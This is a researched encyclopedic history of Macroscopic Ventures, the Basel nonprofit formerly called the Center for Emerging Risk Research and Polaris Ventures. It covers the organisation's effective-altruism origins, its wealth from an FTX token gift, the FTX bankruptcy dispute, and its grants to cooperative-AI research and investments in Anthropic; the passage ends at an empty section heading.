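# Macroscopic Ventures: its history as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures

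## The Swiss effective altruism groups and the founding of the Center for Emerging Risk Research

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, that makes grants and investments, mainly to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and reportedly took its present name in 2024.

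The Center for Emerging Risk Research, Polaris Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures are names for the same legal entity, which has the Swiss commercial register number CHE-455.562.321. The number appears in the Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021), in the entry for Polaris Ventures at Moneyhouse, a Swiss company-data service, and in OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a copy of the register data from June 2026. The organisation is unrelated to Polaris Partners, a venture capital firm in Boston. It grew out of a group of effective altruists in Basel and Berlin who had turned from charity fundraising and animal politics to preventing extreme suffering in the far future.

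### The Effective Altruism Foundation and s-risks

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who has lectured on it, describes it as "helping as much as we can, while counting everyone equally". Members have given to global health charities, campaigned against factory farming and worked on risks from new technologies.

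The movement in Basel began as two associations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland. GBS Switzerland passed its activities and money to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later, according to EAF's *ANBI Information*, a page for Dutch donors. EAF worked from Basel and Berlin, and it lists among its projects a political group for animals, a study of suffering among wild animals and a ballot initiative on the city of Zurich's development aid. Another project, Raising for Effective Giving (REG), asked professional poker players to pledge part of their income to charity and has raised over $14 million since 2014, by EAF's count. EAF planned for 11 to 16 full-time staff in 2018.

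The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had a research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which mainly studied s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale in the future. By the end of 2018, this work was displacing EAF's other activities. In *Our plans for 2019*, EAF said it would hand most of its community building in German-speaking countries to other groups, and it named s-risks from advanced AI as its current focus.

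The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* explains the group's reasoning. S-risks could arise from malevolence, accident or conflict, and the researchers considered conflict one of the most important and tractable causes. They worried particularly about strategic threats. A powerful AI system, or a person using one, might threaten to cause great suffering in order to win concessions from an opponent who cares about preventing it, and might carry out the threat if bargaining failed. Such questions belong to game theory and decision theory, both of which later appeared in CERR's statutes.

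In late 2019 the group, then a team of six, moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where it expected to attract and keep staff more easily and to be closer to other researchers. During 2020 EAF and FRI brought their s-risk work together under the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

The group took its new name before it had its own legal body. In its plans for 2020 it still called EAF its "parent organization", and running CLR was the Effective Altruism Foundation's biggest activity in 2021. A separate British charity dates from 7 July 2021, according to OpenCharities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, which draws on the charity register for England and Wales. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* still listed finishing the transfer from the Swiss nonprofit to the British one as a task. EAF gives 2013 as the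 year it founded CLR, which must refer to FRI, since the name CLR came later. CERR was therefore founded while EAF was still the parent of the s-risk researchers, and in the same year that they left Berlin. EAF was no longer active by 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation*, a wiki article on the movement's main discussion site.

### Registration, purpose and legal form

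CERR entered the commercial register of the canton of Basel-Stadt on 18 September 2019, according to Moneyhouse. Some accounts have placed its founding a year later. CLR called CERR "newly founded" in its review of 2020, published that December, and the EA Forum wiki at first gave 2020 as the founding year. An editor changed this to 2019 in May 2021, when the article also gained references to a Swiss register listing and CERR's website. Macroscopic itself gives 2019 in *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist.

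CLR's wording is compatible with the earlier date. In the same review it wrote that some of its staff had begun advising CERR "last year", meaning 2019, and that CERR would soon make an announcement about its work. Fifteen months after registration, then, CERR had still to introduce itself to the public, and "newly founded" was a natural way to present it. (CLR was loose about the dates: its next review describes the advising as something it started in 2021.)

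September 2019 is the latest possible date for CERR's founding. Under the Swiss Civil Code, an association with a non-commercial purpose exists as soon as its founders adopt written statutes that show their intention to form one, and many associations never register. CERR's founders may have adopted their statutes weeks or months earlier.

The statutes give CERR's aim as improving the quality of life of future generations as fully as possible, especially through research on technological risks and ways of avoiding them. They name the relevant fields: artificial intelligence, decision and game theory, priority-setting, moral philosophy, population ethics (which deals with the value of creating more or fewer lives), and peace and conflict studies. CERR was to pursue its aim by doing research and raising and giving out money. Moneyhouse's copy of this text carries the Polaris name, but the summary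 in business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021) has the same aim and much the same list of fields. The register notice of the July 2022 amendment also mentions no change except the name.

Much of the text resembles EAF's charter with a narrower subject. EAF existed to improve the quality of life of as many sentient beings as possible, "möglichst umfassend" (as extensively as possible). CERR's statutes used the same construction and the same German phrase, but referred to future generations instead of sentient beings. Both organisations were also to use scientific methods, work in Switzerland and abroad, and seek no profit. Clauses about profit and place of work are common among Swiss charities, so they are weak evidence of a link between the two texts. The shared statement of purpose is more distinctive, and whoever drafted CERR's statutes probably consulted EAF's charter.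 The list of fields is also close to CLR's research interests for 2020, which included decision-making by rational agents, population ethics and conflict between great powers. However, CERR's statutes did not mention suffering, s-risks, or two of EAF's older causes, poverty and animals.

CERR was legally an association (Verein). The members of an association elect a board to run it and can vote to change its statutes. A foundation (Stiftung) has no members, and its board must spend the money a founder has set aside on the purpose the founder chose, under the supervision of a public authority. EAF was a foundation, with the register number CHE-224.216.939 and a charter in which the founder reserved the right to change the foundation's purpose.

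CLR nevertheless called CERR "this foundation" in its review of 2020, and journalists have also used the word. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarizes a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy report, calls the organization a "charitable foundation". In everyday English, almost any grantmaking charity can be called a foundation, and neither CLR nor the reporters were using the word in its Swiss legal sense.

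CERR's legal form matters to the question of who controlled it, because ultimate authority in an association lies with the members' meeting. The commercial register names board members and authorised signatories but not ordinary members. The Canton of Basel-Stadt requires some associations, including those that mainly collect or distribute charitable money abroad, to have a representative who lives in Switzerland and has access to the list of members, which is not public.

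### The four board members

In 2021, CERR's website listed four board members: Ruairí Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. All four had ties to EAF or CLR. The same four were on the board in the register data of 2023 and 2026.

Donnelly is an Irish citizen whose registered residence was Berlin until he moved to New York. By his own account, he had earlier been executive director of REG, the poker charity, and had been interested in extending its work to people in trading and finance. He also belonged to FRI. He then became one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and, from 2019, chief of staff at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose tokens became an early source of CERR's money. He stayed in touch with the s-risk group in these years. CLR's plans for 2020 thank him for comments on the draft, and in 2021 he chaired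 CLR's board while he was president of CERR's.

The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary describes Donnelly as a co-founder of the charity. A reasonable guess is that the other three founded it with him, but the register records officers rather than founders, and CERR's board list is from 2021, two years after the registration.

Althaus, a German citizen, had a research background. He and Lukas Gloor wrote an essay on s-risks as a neglected priority, which CLR recommends as background to its strategy. In 2020 he and Tobias Baumann, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, published an article on long-term risks from malevolent people. CLR counted the article among its own research that year and made malevolence its second focus area. Althaus sat on CLR's board until December 2021. He has also been president of EAF's board, according to an EAF page that includes the accounts for 2022.

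Vollmer led CLR until June 2020, when he left the staff. According to CLR, he replaced Althaus on its board in December 2021. OpenCharities dates his appointment as a trustee of the British charity to 7 July 2021, the day the charity was registered. Both dates can be right if the new charity had its own trustees while an older board still oversaw the whole group. That would fit a half-complete transfer, but this is inference. Vollmer was also on the board of Polaris Ventures, and by 2023 the register listed him as part of its management too.

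Kestenholz had the most junior of the four CLR connections, as a part-time operations analyst who left during 2020. He was the only one of the four with a Swiss address, in Schwanden bei Brienz, until a register notice of June 2023 recorded his move to Amsterdam. The same notice gave signing powers to two people in Zurich, Stefan Huber and Adrian Hutter. This was probably because of the canton's residence rule, since without them the organisation would have had no registered representative living in Switzerland.

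They may come from the same circle. An Adrian Hutter at Google in Zurich wrote a paper on learning in two-player games after conversations at a CLR workshop in 2019, and CLR listed it among its research for 2020. He is probably the man in the register, because the name, city and interest all match. A Stefan Huber was one of the four poker players who founded REG, according to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*. The evidence for this match is weaker, because his first name and surname are both common in Switzerland.

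All six people in the 2023 notice, including Donnelly, the president, could bind the organisation only by signing jointly with a second person.

### Whether EAF or CLR founded CERR

CERR and EAF had many people in common, but the documents suggest that CERR was not a branch of EAF. EAF's list of its projects and spin-offs includes CLR, REG and even the Sentience Institute, a think tank to which it gave some initial funding, but not CERR. EAF names CERR among its outside funders, alongside the Open Philanthropy Project and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CLR also described CERR as a separate nonprofit and said its own grant fund would operate independently of CERR. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and groups that share officers may have reasons to stress their separateness. But the register shows that EAF and CERR were at least formally separate, with different numbers, legal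 forms and governing documents.

The personal ties still gave each side influence over the other. In 2021 Donnelly headed both boards, CLR's staff advised CERR on grants, and CERR helped to fund CLR. If either depended on the other financially, it was CLR, even though CERR was the offshoot.

Althaus's two offices raise a similar question about EAF. Its conflict-of-interest policy covers board members who also owe a duty to another charity, and he was vice president of an organisation that had funded EAF. But EAF's register of interests lists no current conflicts, which may well have been accurate if the funding had ended by the time he took office.

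EAF or CLR could still have had a legal role in founding CERR, because Swiss associations can have organisations as members. The names of those who adopted CERR's first statutes would show whether either group was among them, but they are not in the public record.

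## The FTX token donation, the growth of assets and the dispute over the money

Most of CERR's wealth came from one gift in 2019, when Ruairí Donnelly, then chief of staff at the exchange FTX, donated a large block of FTT, the exchange's digital token. The main public account is Alexander Saeedy's Wall Street Journal report of 14 February 2023, which draws on the charity's financial statements, Donnelly's lawyer and unnamed people familiar with the matter.

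### The gift of FTT

FTT gave holders lower trading fees on FTX. The total supply was 350 million tokens, half of them reserved for the exchange's treasury, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Token*. Weeks before public trading opened, FTX offered early employees tokens at 5 cents each. Donnelly accepted and asked the company to exchange $562,000 of his salary for FTT. FTX then sent the tokens to the charity at his request, as a grant. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, the salary figure comes from Donnelly's lawyer and the account of the transfer comes from the charity's financial statements.

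$562,000 buys 11.24 million tokens at the staff price of 5 cents each, or about 3% of the total supply. Public trading opened at $1, which made the tokens worth $11.24 million. The staff discount was worth about $10.7 million on paper. CERR could not have raised that sum on the first day, because selling so many tokens at once would have pushed the price down. Donnelly had also taken a risk by giving up salary for a token that did not yet have a public market.

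The exact date of the transfer is unclear. CoinDesk dates the launch of FTT to 8 May 2019, and CERR entered the commercial register that September. If FTX sent the tokens as soon as Donnelly bought them, CERR must already have existed as an unregistered association. If FTX sent them after registration, they were probably worth far more than $562,000 by then. The accounts could therefore show the gift as half a million dollars or as more than eleven million, depending on the date and the method of valuation.

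One of Donnelly's colleagues at FTX and the closely tied Alameda Research also gave the charity FTT worth $30,000, according to the lawyer's remarks in CryptoPotato's retelling of the Journal report. It is unknown how the lawyer arrived at that value. The gift would have been 600,000 tokens if valued at the staff price, worth $600,000 when trading opened, or 30,000 tokens if valued at the opening price. Either way, it was much smaller than Donnelly's.

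CERR made millions of dollars selling FTT in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly was helping to run the charity and held a senior post at FTX, the company behind the token. (CryptoPotato says public trading began in 2020, but Portal Cripto gives a closing price of $2.14 for 2019, so trading must have begun by then.) Donnelly resigned from FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the charity.

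### Reported assets from 2020 to 2023

Four of the five public figures for the organisation's assets come from the EA Forum's wiki article. It puts CERR's equity at around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million in September 2021, and the assets of the newly renamed Polaris Ventures at around $200 million in July 2022. The fifth, about $150 million in February 2023, comes from the Journal report, as Coinlive and CryptoPotato retell it.

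The editors described the assets behind both 2021 figures as mostly illiquid, meaning hard to convert quickly into cash. They probably took the figures from CERR's transparency page, which the article listed as a reference, but the article's history does not give a source for each figure.

The $45 million figure has a weaker basis. The wiki credited it to the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of 2020, which Stefan Torges posted on the forum that December. The figure doesn't appear in the forum post, the comments below it, or the version on the Center's own website. In its passage about CERR, the website version includes a sentence about plans to recommend grants to "this foundation" that the forum post lacks. Someone therefore edited at least one version, and an earlier text may have contained the $45 million. The wiki editor could also have taken the number from somewhere else and cited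 the wrong page. The figure is best treated as a contemporary estimate whose origin is unconfirmed.

The price of FTT is a rough check on all five figures. The last column of the table shows how many tokens CERR would have needed to reach each figure if FTT had been its only asset.

| Date | Reported assets | Nearest FTT prices | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | $5.77 (end of 2020) | 7.8 million |
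| Late May 2021 | $350 million | $61.28 (11 May), $22.79 (26 June) | 5.7 to 15.4 million |
| September 2021 | $550 million | $66.33 (early September), $85.02 (9 September) | 6.5 to 8.3 million |
| July 2022 | $200 million | $38.31 (end of 2021), $22.08 (8 November 2022) | 5.2 to 9.1 million |
| February 2023 | $150 million | about $1 (November 2022) | 150 million |

Most of these prices come from Portal Cripto, and other sources broadly agree. CoinDesk also put FTT at about $61 in May 2021 and $85 at its peak that September. The $66.33 price comes from Forkast, which reported it in the week FTX bought the derivatives platform LedgerX. The price for 8 November 2022 comes from CoinGecko, and Fortune (2022) put the token at about $1 ten days later.

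A constant holding of about 7.8 million tokens would fit the first four figures fairly well. It would have been worth $45 million at the end of 2020. A value of $350 million in late May 2021 would require a price of about $45, which is between the 11 May high and the late June low. The September figure would require about $70, a price FTT passed as it rose from $66 to $85. The July 2022 figure would require about $26, which is plausible because the token fell from $38 to $22 over the surrounding months.

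A holding of 7.8 million tokens would also be consistent with the early sales, since it is about 70% of Donnelly's gift. If CERR had kept all 11.24 million tokens, they would have been worth around $956 million at the peak on 9 September 2021. The rise from $45 million to $550 million therefore probably came mainly from the price of FTT. This is an inference from prices, but it agrees with the Journal's sources, who attributed most of the charity's wealth to the original transfer.

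The calculation is still rough. CERR had cash from its sales, so it may have held fewer than 7.8 million tokens in late 2020. The price was also moving fast in September 2021. Forkast reported a jump of more than 40% within days of the LedgerX purchase, so a valuation made a few days earlier could have been far lower. Much of the crypto market rose and fell at about the same time, so a charity that had exchanged some of its FTT for other coins might have reported similar totals.

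Although FTT traded publicly, it could explain why the assets were mostly illiquid. Forkast put the market value of all FTT in circulation at $6.19 billion when the price was $66.33, which implies about 93 million tokens. A holding of 7.8 million would have been more than 8% of them, too large to sell quickly at the quoted price. Restrictions on reselling staff tokens could also have made the holding illiquid, though no account of the gift mentions any. CERR also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and shares in private companies are hard to sell. But Anthropic was only founded in 2021, so a stake in it is unlikely to explain much of the growth by that May.

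Polaris had probably sold most of its remaining FTT before FTX began to collapse. If it had still held 7.8 million tokens, they would have been worth less than $8 million afterwards, at about $1 each, yet Polaris still had assets of about $150 million. Its reported assets had fallen by only $50 million since July 2022. If its other assets kept their value and it made no large grants in between, it cannot have had much more than $50 million in FTT when the collapse began, or a little over 2 million tokens at the price of 8 November. Sales during the long decline from $85 would also help to explain why its assets fell from $550 million to $200 million, since CERR would have received less for each token than the price used in the September valuation. The grants it is known to have promised by then, $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University, are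 far too small to account for the fall.

### The frozen account

Polaris had sold most of its FTT before the price dropped, if that reading is right, but it still had money on the exchange. In November 2022 the price of FTT dropped, and Alameda could not repay its lenders. FTX had used customers' funds to cover the gap, as Fortune explains. The exchange halted withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. By 13 November FTT was at $2.10, according to CoinGecko.

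About $30 million of Polaris's money was stuck on FTX, a fifth of the $150 million. If that total counted the frozen money at face value, as the retellings suggest, Polaris had about $120 million elsewhere. Digital Money Box's *Former FTX Executive Accused of Fueling a Charity Through Discounted FTT Purchase* calls Polaris a major creditor in the bankruptcy.

None of the retellings includes a description of what the account contained. It probably did not hold $30 million of FTT at the post-crash price of $2.10, because that would be more than 14 million tokens, and Donnelly had given only 11.24 million. It more likely held dollars or other coins, though it may have held a smaller amount of FTT valued at the pre-crash price.

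Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar, according to people familiar with the matter. Creditors of a bankrupt company often do this to get a small sum immediately rather than wait years for an uncertain payment. Polaris would have received $3 million for each ten cents on the dollar and given up its claim to anything the estate later paid. It is not public whether Polaris found a buyer, or at what price.

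Some of the crypto press misreported these events. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* claimed that selling the tokens at $1 had netted the charity $150 million, but 11.24 million tokens at $1 come to about $11 million. The $150 million was the charity's total assets in 2023. CryptoSlate also reported that Polaris had filed a motion asking the court to unlock its funds, while the other retellings describe only an attempt to sell the claim. Its quotation from a supposed court filing of 14 February appears to be the statement that Donnelly's lawyer gave to the Journal, so the report of a motion was probably a misunderstanding.

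### The criticism and the lawyer's reply

The price is open to objection because, according to the Journal, FTX let Donnelly buy tokens at 5 cents when the public could not, and within weeks the public was paying $1. CERR profited from that gap and from the later rise in the market, and the cash came from the buyers of its tokens. Donnelly also had a senior job at FTX during some of the sales, so he might have known more about the token's prospects than those buyers did. The published summaries contain no allegation that he traded on confidential information.

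Donnelly's lawyer, Jason P.W. Halperin, answered that the tokens were his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". He said that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct, according to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from Halperin's law firm, Mintz. He also argued that Donnelly had intended to give part of his income to charity since he started at Alameda in 2017.

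The reply is mainly about who owned the tokens. FTX had sent them directly to the charity, which made the transfer look like a corporate donation, and the creditors of a bankrupt company may try to recover money it gave away. If FTX owed Donnelly the tokens as pay, the donation was his rather than the company's. The charity's statements support the lawyer's account of the transfer, but the lawyer is the only public source for the claim that Donnelly took tokens in place of salary.

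Even if the lawyer is right about ownership, the objection about the price remains. Donnelly gave up $562,000 in wages, and about 95% of the tokens' value at the opening price came from the discount. Companies often pay early employees partly in cheap shares or options, and FTX may have meant the discount that way. If so, the tokens were legitimately his to give, but most of the charity's early wealth still came from a price that outsiders could not get.

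Ownership mattered because FTX's new managers were trying to recover donations. In December 2022 they said they would arrange for charities and political campaigns to return FTX money and would take legal action against those that refused, according to CryptoSlate. The estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group and started with the largest. By the time of a court-appointed examiner's 2024 report, the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, Open Philanthropy noted in a post for affected charities. The passage it quoted from the report does not name the nonprofits.

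One of the charities that paid was the British arm of Effective Ventures, an organisation that ran several effective altruism projects. It returned $4.3 million, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). Polaris's tokens, by contrast, dated from 2019, about three years before the bankruptcy, and Donnelly's lawyer maintained that they had not been FTX's funds. US bankruptcy law generally lets an estate recover such transfers if they were made within two years before the bankruptcy, although the estate can also use state laws that often allow four. The age of the gift therefore made recovery harder but not impossible.

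There is no public report of a later suit by the FTX estate against Polaris or of a settlement between them. A claim in the bankruptcy court or a private settlement could have gone unreported.

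## The first grants and investments, 2020 to 2022

CERR's first known pledge was to CLR, which reported it in December 2020. Partly on the advice of CLR's staff, CERR made three larger commitments in 2021: an investment in the AI company Anthropic, $15 million for a new Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), and $3 million for a research lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

### CLR's advice on grants

CLR gives two dates for the start of this advice, 2019 and 2021, which probably refer to different kinds of advice. Staff may have given general advice from 2019 and proposed specific grants from 2021. In December 2020, CLR said it would start recommending grants once it had built up its capacity, and the 2021 date comes from a passage about grant recommendations in its review of 2021. The subject of the early advice is unknown.

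CLR had meant to choose grants by studying whole fields, because it had found open application rounds of little value. During 2020 its staff briefly investigated three areas: extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, malevolent people, and machine learning research on bargaining. They were already looking for grants in the last area but wanted to do more research of their own before recommending many.

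A year later, CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations but said it had "failed to make progress" on systematic studies of causes and interventions. Its staff had usually looked into opportunities they heard about through their network instead. This criticism is credible because CLR had little reason to invent a fault, but the claim of rigour is harder to check because the recommendations are not public. A key researcher on malevolence was also too ill to work for most of 2021, which may be why none of the three commitments dealt with that subject.

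The CLR Fund, which stayed separate from CERR, mainly supported individual researchers, and CLR could not use it for running costs. Between July 2021 and December 2022, CLR recommended nine grants totaling $304,350, which the Effective Altruism Foundation paid, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022). CERR's commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation was almost fifty times that total, so advising CERR gave CLR influence over far more money than the CLR Fund did.

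### Why conflict between AI systems mattered

Two of the three commitments were for cooperative AI, which is research on how AI systems and the people they act for can cooperate and avoid conflict. CLR feared that powerful AI systems might carry out terrible threats if bargaining between them broke down. By 2020 its researchers were focusing on why that might happen even between capable systems.

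One cause is the equilibrium selection problem. In many bargaining situations, several agreements would be stable if both sides expected them, but the two sides may expect different ones. Suppose two AI systems must divide a resource, and one has learned to treat an equal split as fair while the other has learned to divide by need. Each may reject the other's offer as unfair and punish the other system for holding out. The systems' starting beliefs can cause a similar failure, for example if one system mistakes a sincere threat for a bluff. CLR thought AI developers could reduce such risks by coordinating on certain features of their systems.

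CLR also studied surrogate goals. A designer would give an AI system an extra goal of little importance, so that an opponent would threaten that goal instead of something people care about. If bargaining then failed, the opponent would carry out a much less harmful threat. The idea works only if the system responds to threats against the surrogate goal as it would to threats against what people care about, since an opponent would otherwise have no reason to switch targets.

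Research on cooperation could also make conflict worse. An AI system that can bind itself to keep an agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and one that understands other agents well can deceive them more easily. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges both dangers and aims for "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that benefit everyone than on skills also useful for harm. For funders worried about threats, a badly chosen grant could strengthen the abilities they feared. In 2021 CLR had only begun to work out what differential progress on cooperation would mean, so CERR committed its money before its advisers had settled the question.

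### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The founders of CAIF announced it in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. CAIF would give grants and scholarships and organise workshops and seminars. An early version of its website lists five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and CERR's president, Ruairí Donnelly. In a statement on the site, CERR expressed support for research on cooperation "for the benefit of all of humanity". CERR did not mention s-risks in the statement or in its statutes.

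CLR's staff helped to set up CAIF as well as recommending it. Three of them formed a transition team, joined by Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student and former CLR summer fellow who later became CAIF's research director. The trustees took office in June 2021, but CAIF became a registered charity only on 12 December 2022, according to OpenCharities.

The money arrived slowly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists funds of about £127,000 on 1 July 2022, more than a year after the announcement. For the following six months it records £2.4 million of income, nearly all of it still unpaid at the end of the year, and only £12,750 in grants made. In 2023 CAIF received £1.95 million from Polaris Ventures (CERR's name by then), one instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million.

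That commitment was worth roughly $11 million at the exchange rates of the time, about $4 million less than the original promise. CERR may have paid for some early work separately, or Polaris may have reduced its pledge after its assets fell. CAIF's later website still lists the figure as $15 million and the donor as Macroscopic Ventures. This is some evidence against a reduction, although organisations often leave old figures online.

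Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) rose to £1.8 million in 2023, mostly for universities, including Stanford and Harvard. It is hard to say how much this research has reduced the risk of conflict. CAIF wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, which covers its work to the end of 2024, that it was still early to judge the long-term effects of many grants because the projects had not finished.

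### The lab at Carnegie Mellon

In September 2021 CERR committed $3 million to help establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon, according to the EA Forum. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) added $500,000, which it described in its *Announcements* as its first major grant. CERR was CAIF's founding donor, so nearly all of the $3.5 million probably came from CERR.

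The lab's director, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, was to develop game theory for advanced AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he argues that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, and that many familiar intuitions about games and decisions then start to fail.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. People usually cannot prove in advance what they will do, but two computer programs might be able to read each other's code, and one could choose to cooperate only after verifying that the other would too. Defecting would then lose its advantage. CLR planned to study this kind of mutual transparency in 2022.

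Conitzer already had links to CLR. In 2020 he published a paper on delegated game-playing with Caspar Oesterheld, who had worked at CLR's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. CLR counted the paper among its research for that year. In 2021 the CLR Fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study. These links fit CLR's admission that it relied on its network, but they don't make the lab a poor choice, since few people worked on these questions and anyone well informed about them would probably have known Conitzer.

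The lab also resembled one of CLR's own plans. In December 2020, CLR was considering founding an academic institute, possibly on decision theory and AI, and was in contact with several universities. It is unknown whether those talks led to the Carnegie Mellon grant.

### The investments in Anthropic

CERR invested in Anthropic's Series A, the company's first large funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that the round had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other named investors besides CERR were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. Anthropic planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power and aimed to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer.

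CERR also took part in the Series B, in which Anthropic raised $580 million to build infrastructure for large-scale experiments. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the round on 29 April. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the round. The other named investors were Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Tallinn and CERR. The size of CERR's stake in either round is not public.

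Ellison was a head of Alameda Research and Singh was a senior FTX engineer, so three of the six named investors in the Series B came from the companies where Donnelly had worked until 2020. Most of CERR's wealth came from FTX's token, but a shared source of wealth does not show that the investors acted together.

CLR's advice can be linked only to the first investment, because CLR wrote its review of 2021 before the Series B. In it, CLR described Anthropic only as a new AI company led by Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, and gave no reason for the recommendation. In its announcements, Anthropic discussed the safety of AI systems in general but not conflict between them. CLR's proposals for preventing bargaining failure depended on developers adopting them, so CLR may have valued a developer that took safety seriously. But the investment also helped a new competitor build powerful systems,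 and more developers could mean more opportunities for conflict between their systems.

### CERR's grants to CLR

In 2020, CERR committed to pay roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs, according to CLR. Among effective altruists, the phrase usually means that a donor covers part of a charity's budget in proportion to the donor's resources and leaves the rest to others. CLR estimated that the commitment would extend its reserves from 6.5 to 7.3 months of spending. On CLR's 2021 budget of $1.83 million, the extra 0.8 months was worth only about $120,000.

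In 2021, CERR gave CLR much more than that: about $1.24 million in grants, or two thirds of the budget CLR had set for the year. CERR's reported assets had grown about twelvefold since late 2020, which may have raised the share it considered fair.

CLR credited its good financial position in late 2021 primarily to CERR, and warned that without continued support it "might face serious difficulties" in keeping up its current level of work. Its estimated net assets were 2.07 million Swiss francs, enough for 8.8 months, but most of that was promised donations it had not yet received. The remaining 602,000 francs would have lasted about two and a half months.

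CLR cut its 2023 budget significantly because of a funding shortfall, according to its transparency page. In the *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser*, it sought $2.17 million to extend its reserves to a year and reverse some of the cuts. The shortfall followed the fall in Polaris's assets, but other donors may have been responsible. CLR still named Macroscopic Ventures among its funders in October 2026.

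### Conflicts of interest

CLR advised CERR and depended on its funding, which gave CLR reasons to recommend what CERR already liked and to favour its own projects. Donnelly also chaired CLR's board while he was president of CERR. CLR did not list its own grants among the commitments made on its advice, which suggests that it did not formally recommend itself. But people at CERR who worked with CLR's staff on other grants would still have found it harder to judge CLR's requests impartially.

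The conflict was greater with CAIF. CLR advised CERR to fund an organisation that CLR's staff were going to set up, and Donnelly held office in all three. Amodei was a trustee of CAIF while CERR was an investor in his company. Such overlaps are common in small research fields, where the people who understand a subject often know each other. CLR disclosed most of these ties itself, but disclosure does not keep people with divided loyalties out of a decision.

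On the British side, CLR stated in its accounts that it made all its decisions under a conflict-of-interest policy, and the Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* lists a similar policy for CAIF. At CAIF, a committee that included outside advisers reviewed grant applications, and the trustees made the final decision on grants above £200,000. These rules could limit Donnelly's influence over CAIF's spending, but they did not apply to CERR's decision to fund CAIF.

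CERR is not known to have published a rule on whether board members had to withdraw from decisions about charities they also helped run. The Swiss Civil Code bars members of an association from voting on transactions between the association and themselves, their spouses or their direct relatives. That rule does not clearly cover a grant to another charity that shares a board member.

The two British charities also reported related parties differently. Between July 2021 and December 2022, CLR recorded £2.73 million, about 81% of its income, from unnamed "related parties". Polaris was probably one of them. CAIF reported no related-party transactions in 2023, although Polaris provided almost all its income and Donnelly was a trustee. Both may have followed the rules, since British accounting guidance does not treat two charities as related merely because they share a trustee.

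By October 2023, when CLR approved those accounts, it said it had advised Polaris "in the past". Donnelly had left CLR's board that July.

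## The two changes of name, and the organisation since 2024

CERR became Polaris Ventures on 1 July 2022, according to the Swiss commercial register. It became Macroscopic Ventures between September 2024 and March 2025, judging by the names others used for it, so the reported date of 2024 is plausible but unconfirmed. The organisation is not known to have given a public reason for either change.

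### The change to Polaris Ventures

CERR changed its name by amending its statutes, according to the register notices at Moneyhouse. The official gazette published the change on 1 September 2022, but an editor of the EA Forum wiki had already added the new name to the organisation's entry on 22 July.

The register number stayed the same, and the notice mentions no merger, dissolution or new founding. The organisation amended its statutes again on 15 September 2022, but the gazette published no details because the amendment did not affect anything it had to announce, such as the name or purpose.

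The reasons for the change can only be inferred, but the most likely is that "Center" and "Research" no longer suited an organisation that mainly gave grants and invested. By July 2022 CERR had promised $18 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University, and had joined Anthropic's second funding round two months earlier. "Ventures" is common in the names of firms that invest in startups, so a founder looking for money would have understood it.

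The fit is imperfect, though. The statutes listed research as one of CERR's main activities, and that clause remained after the change. Macroscopic still does some research into what its own priorities should be, according to its Idealist profile. "Ventures" describes a charity's grants no better than "Research" does, so the new name mostly reflected the investments.

CERR may also have wanted a name less like that of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), its adviser and grantee. Both were risk research centers and their boards overlapped, so outsiders could easily have confused them, though nobody involved is known to have complained about this.

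The collapse of FTX cannot have been the reason, because it came four months after the change.

### The change to Macroscopic Ventures

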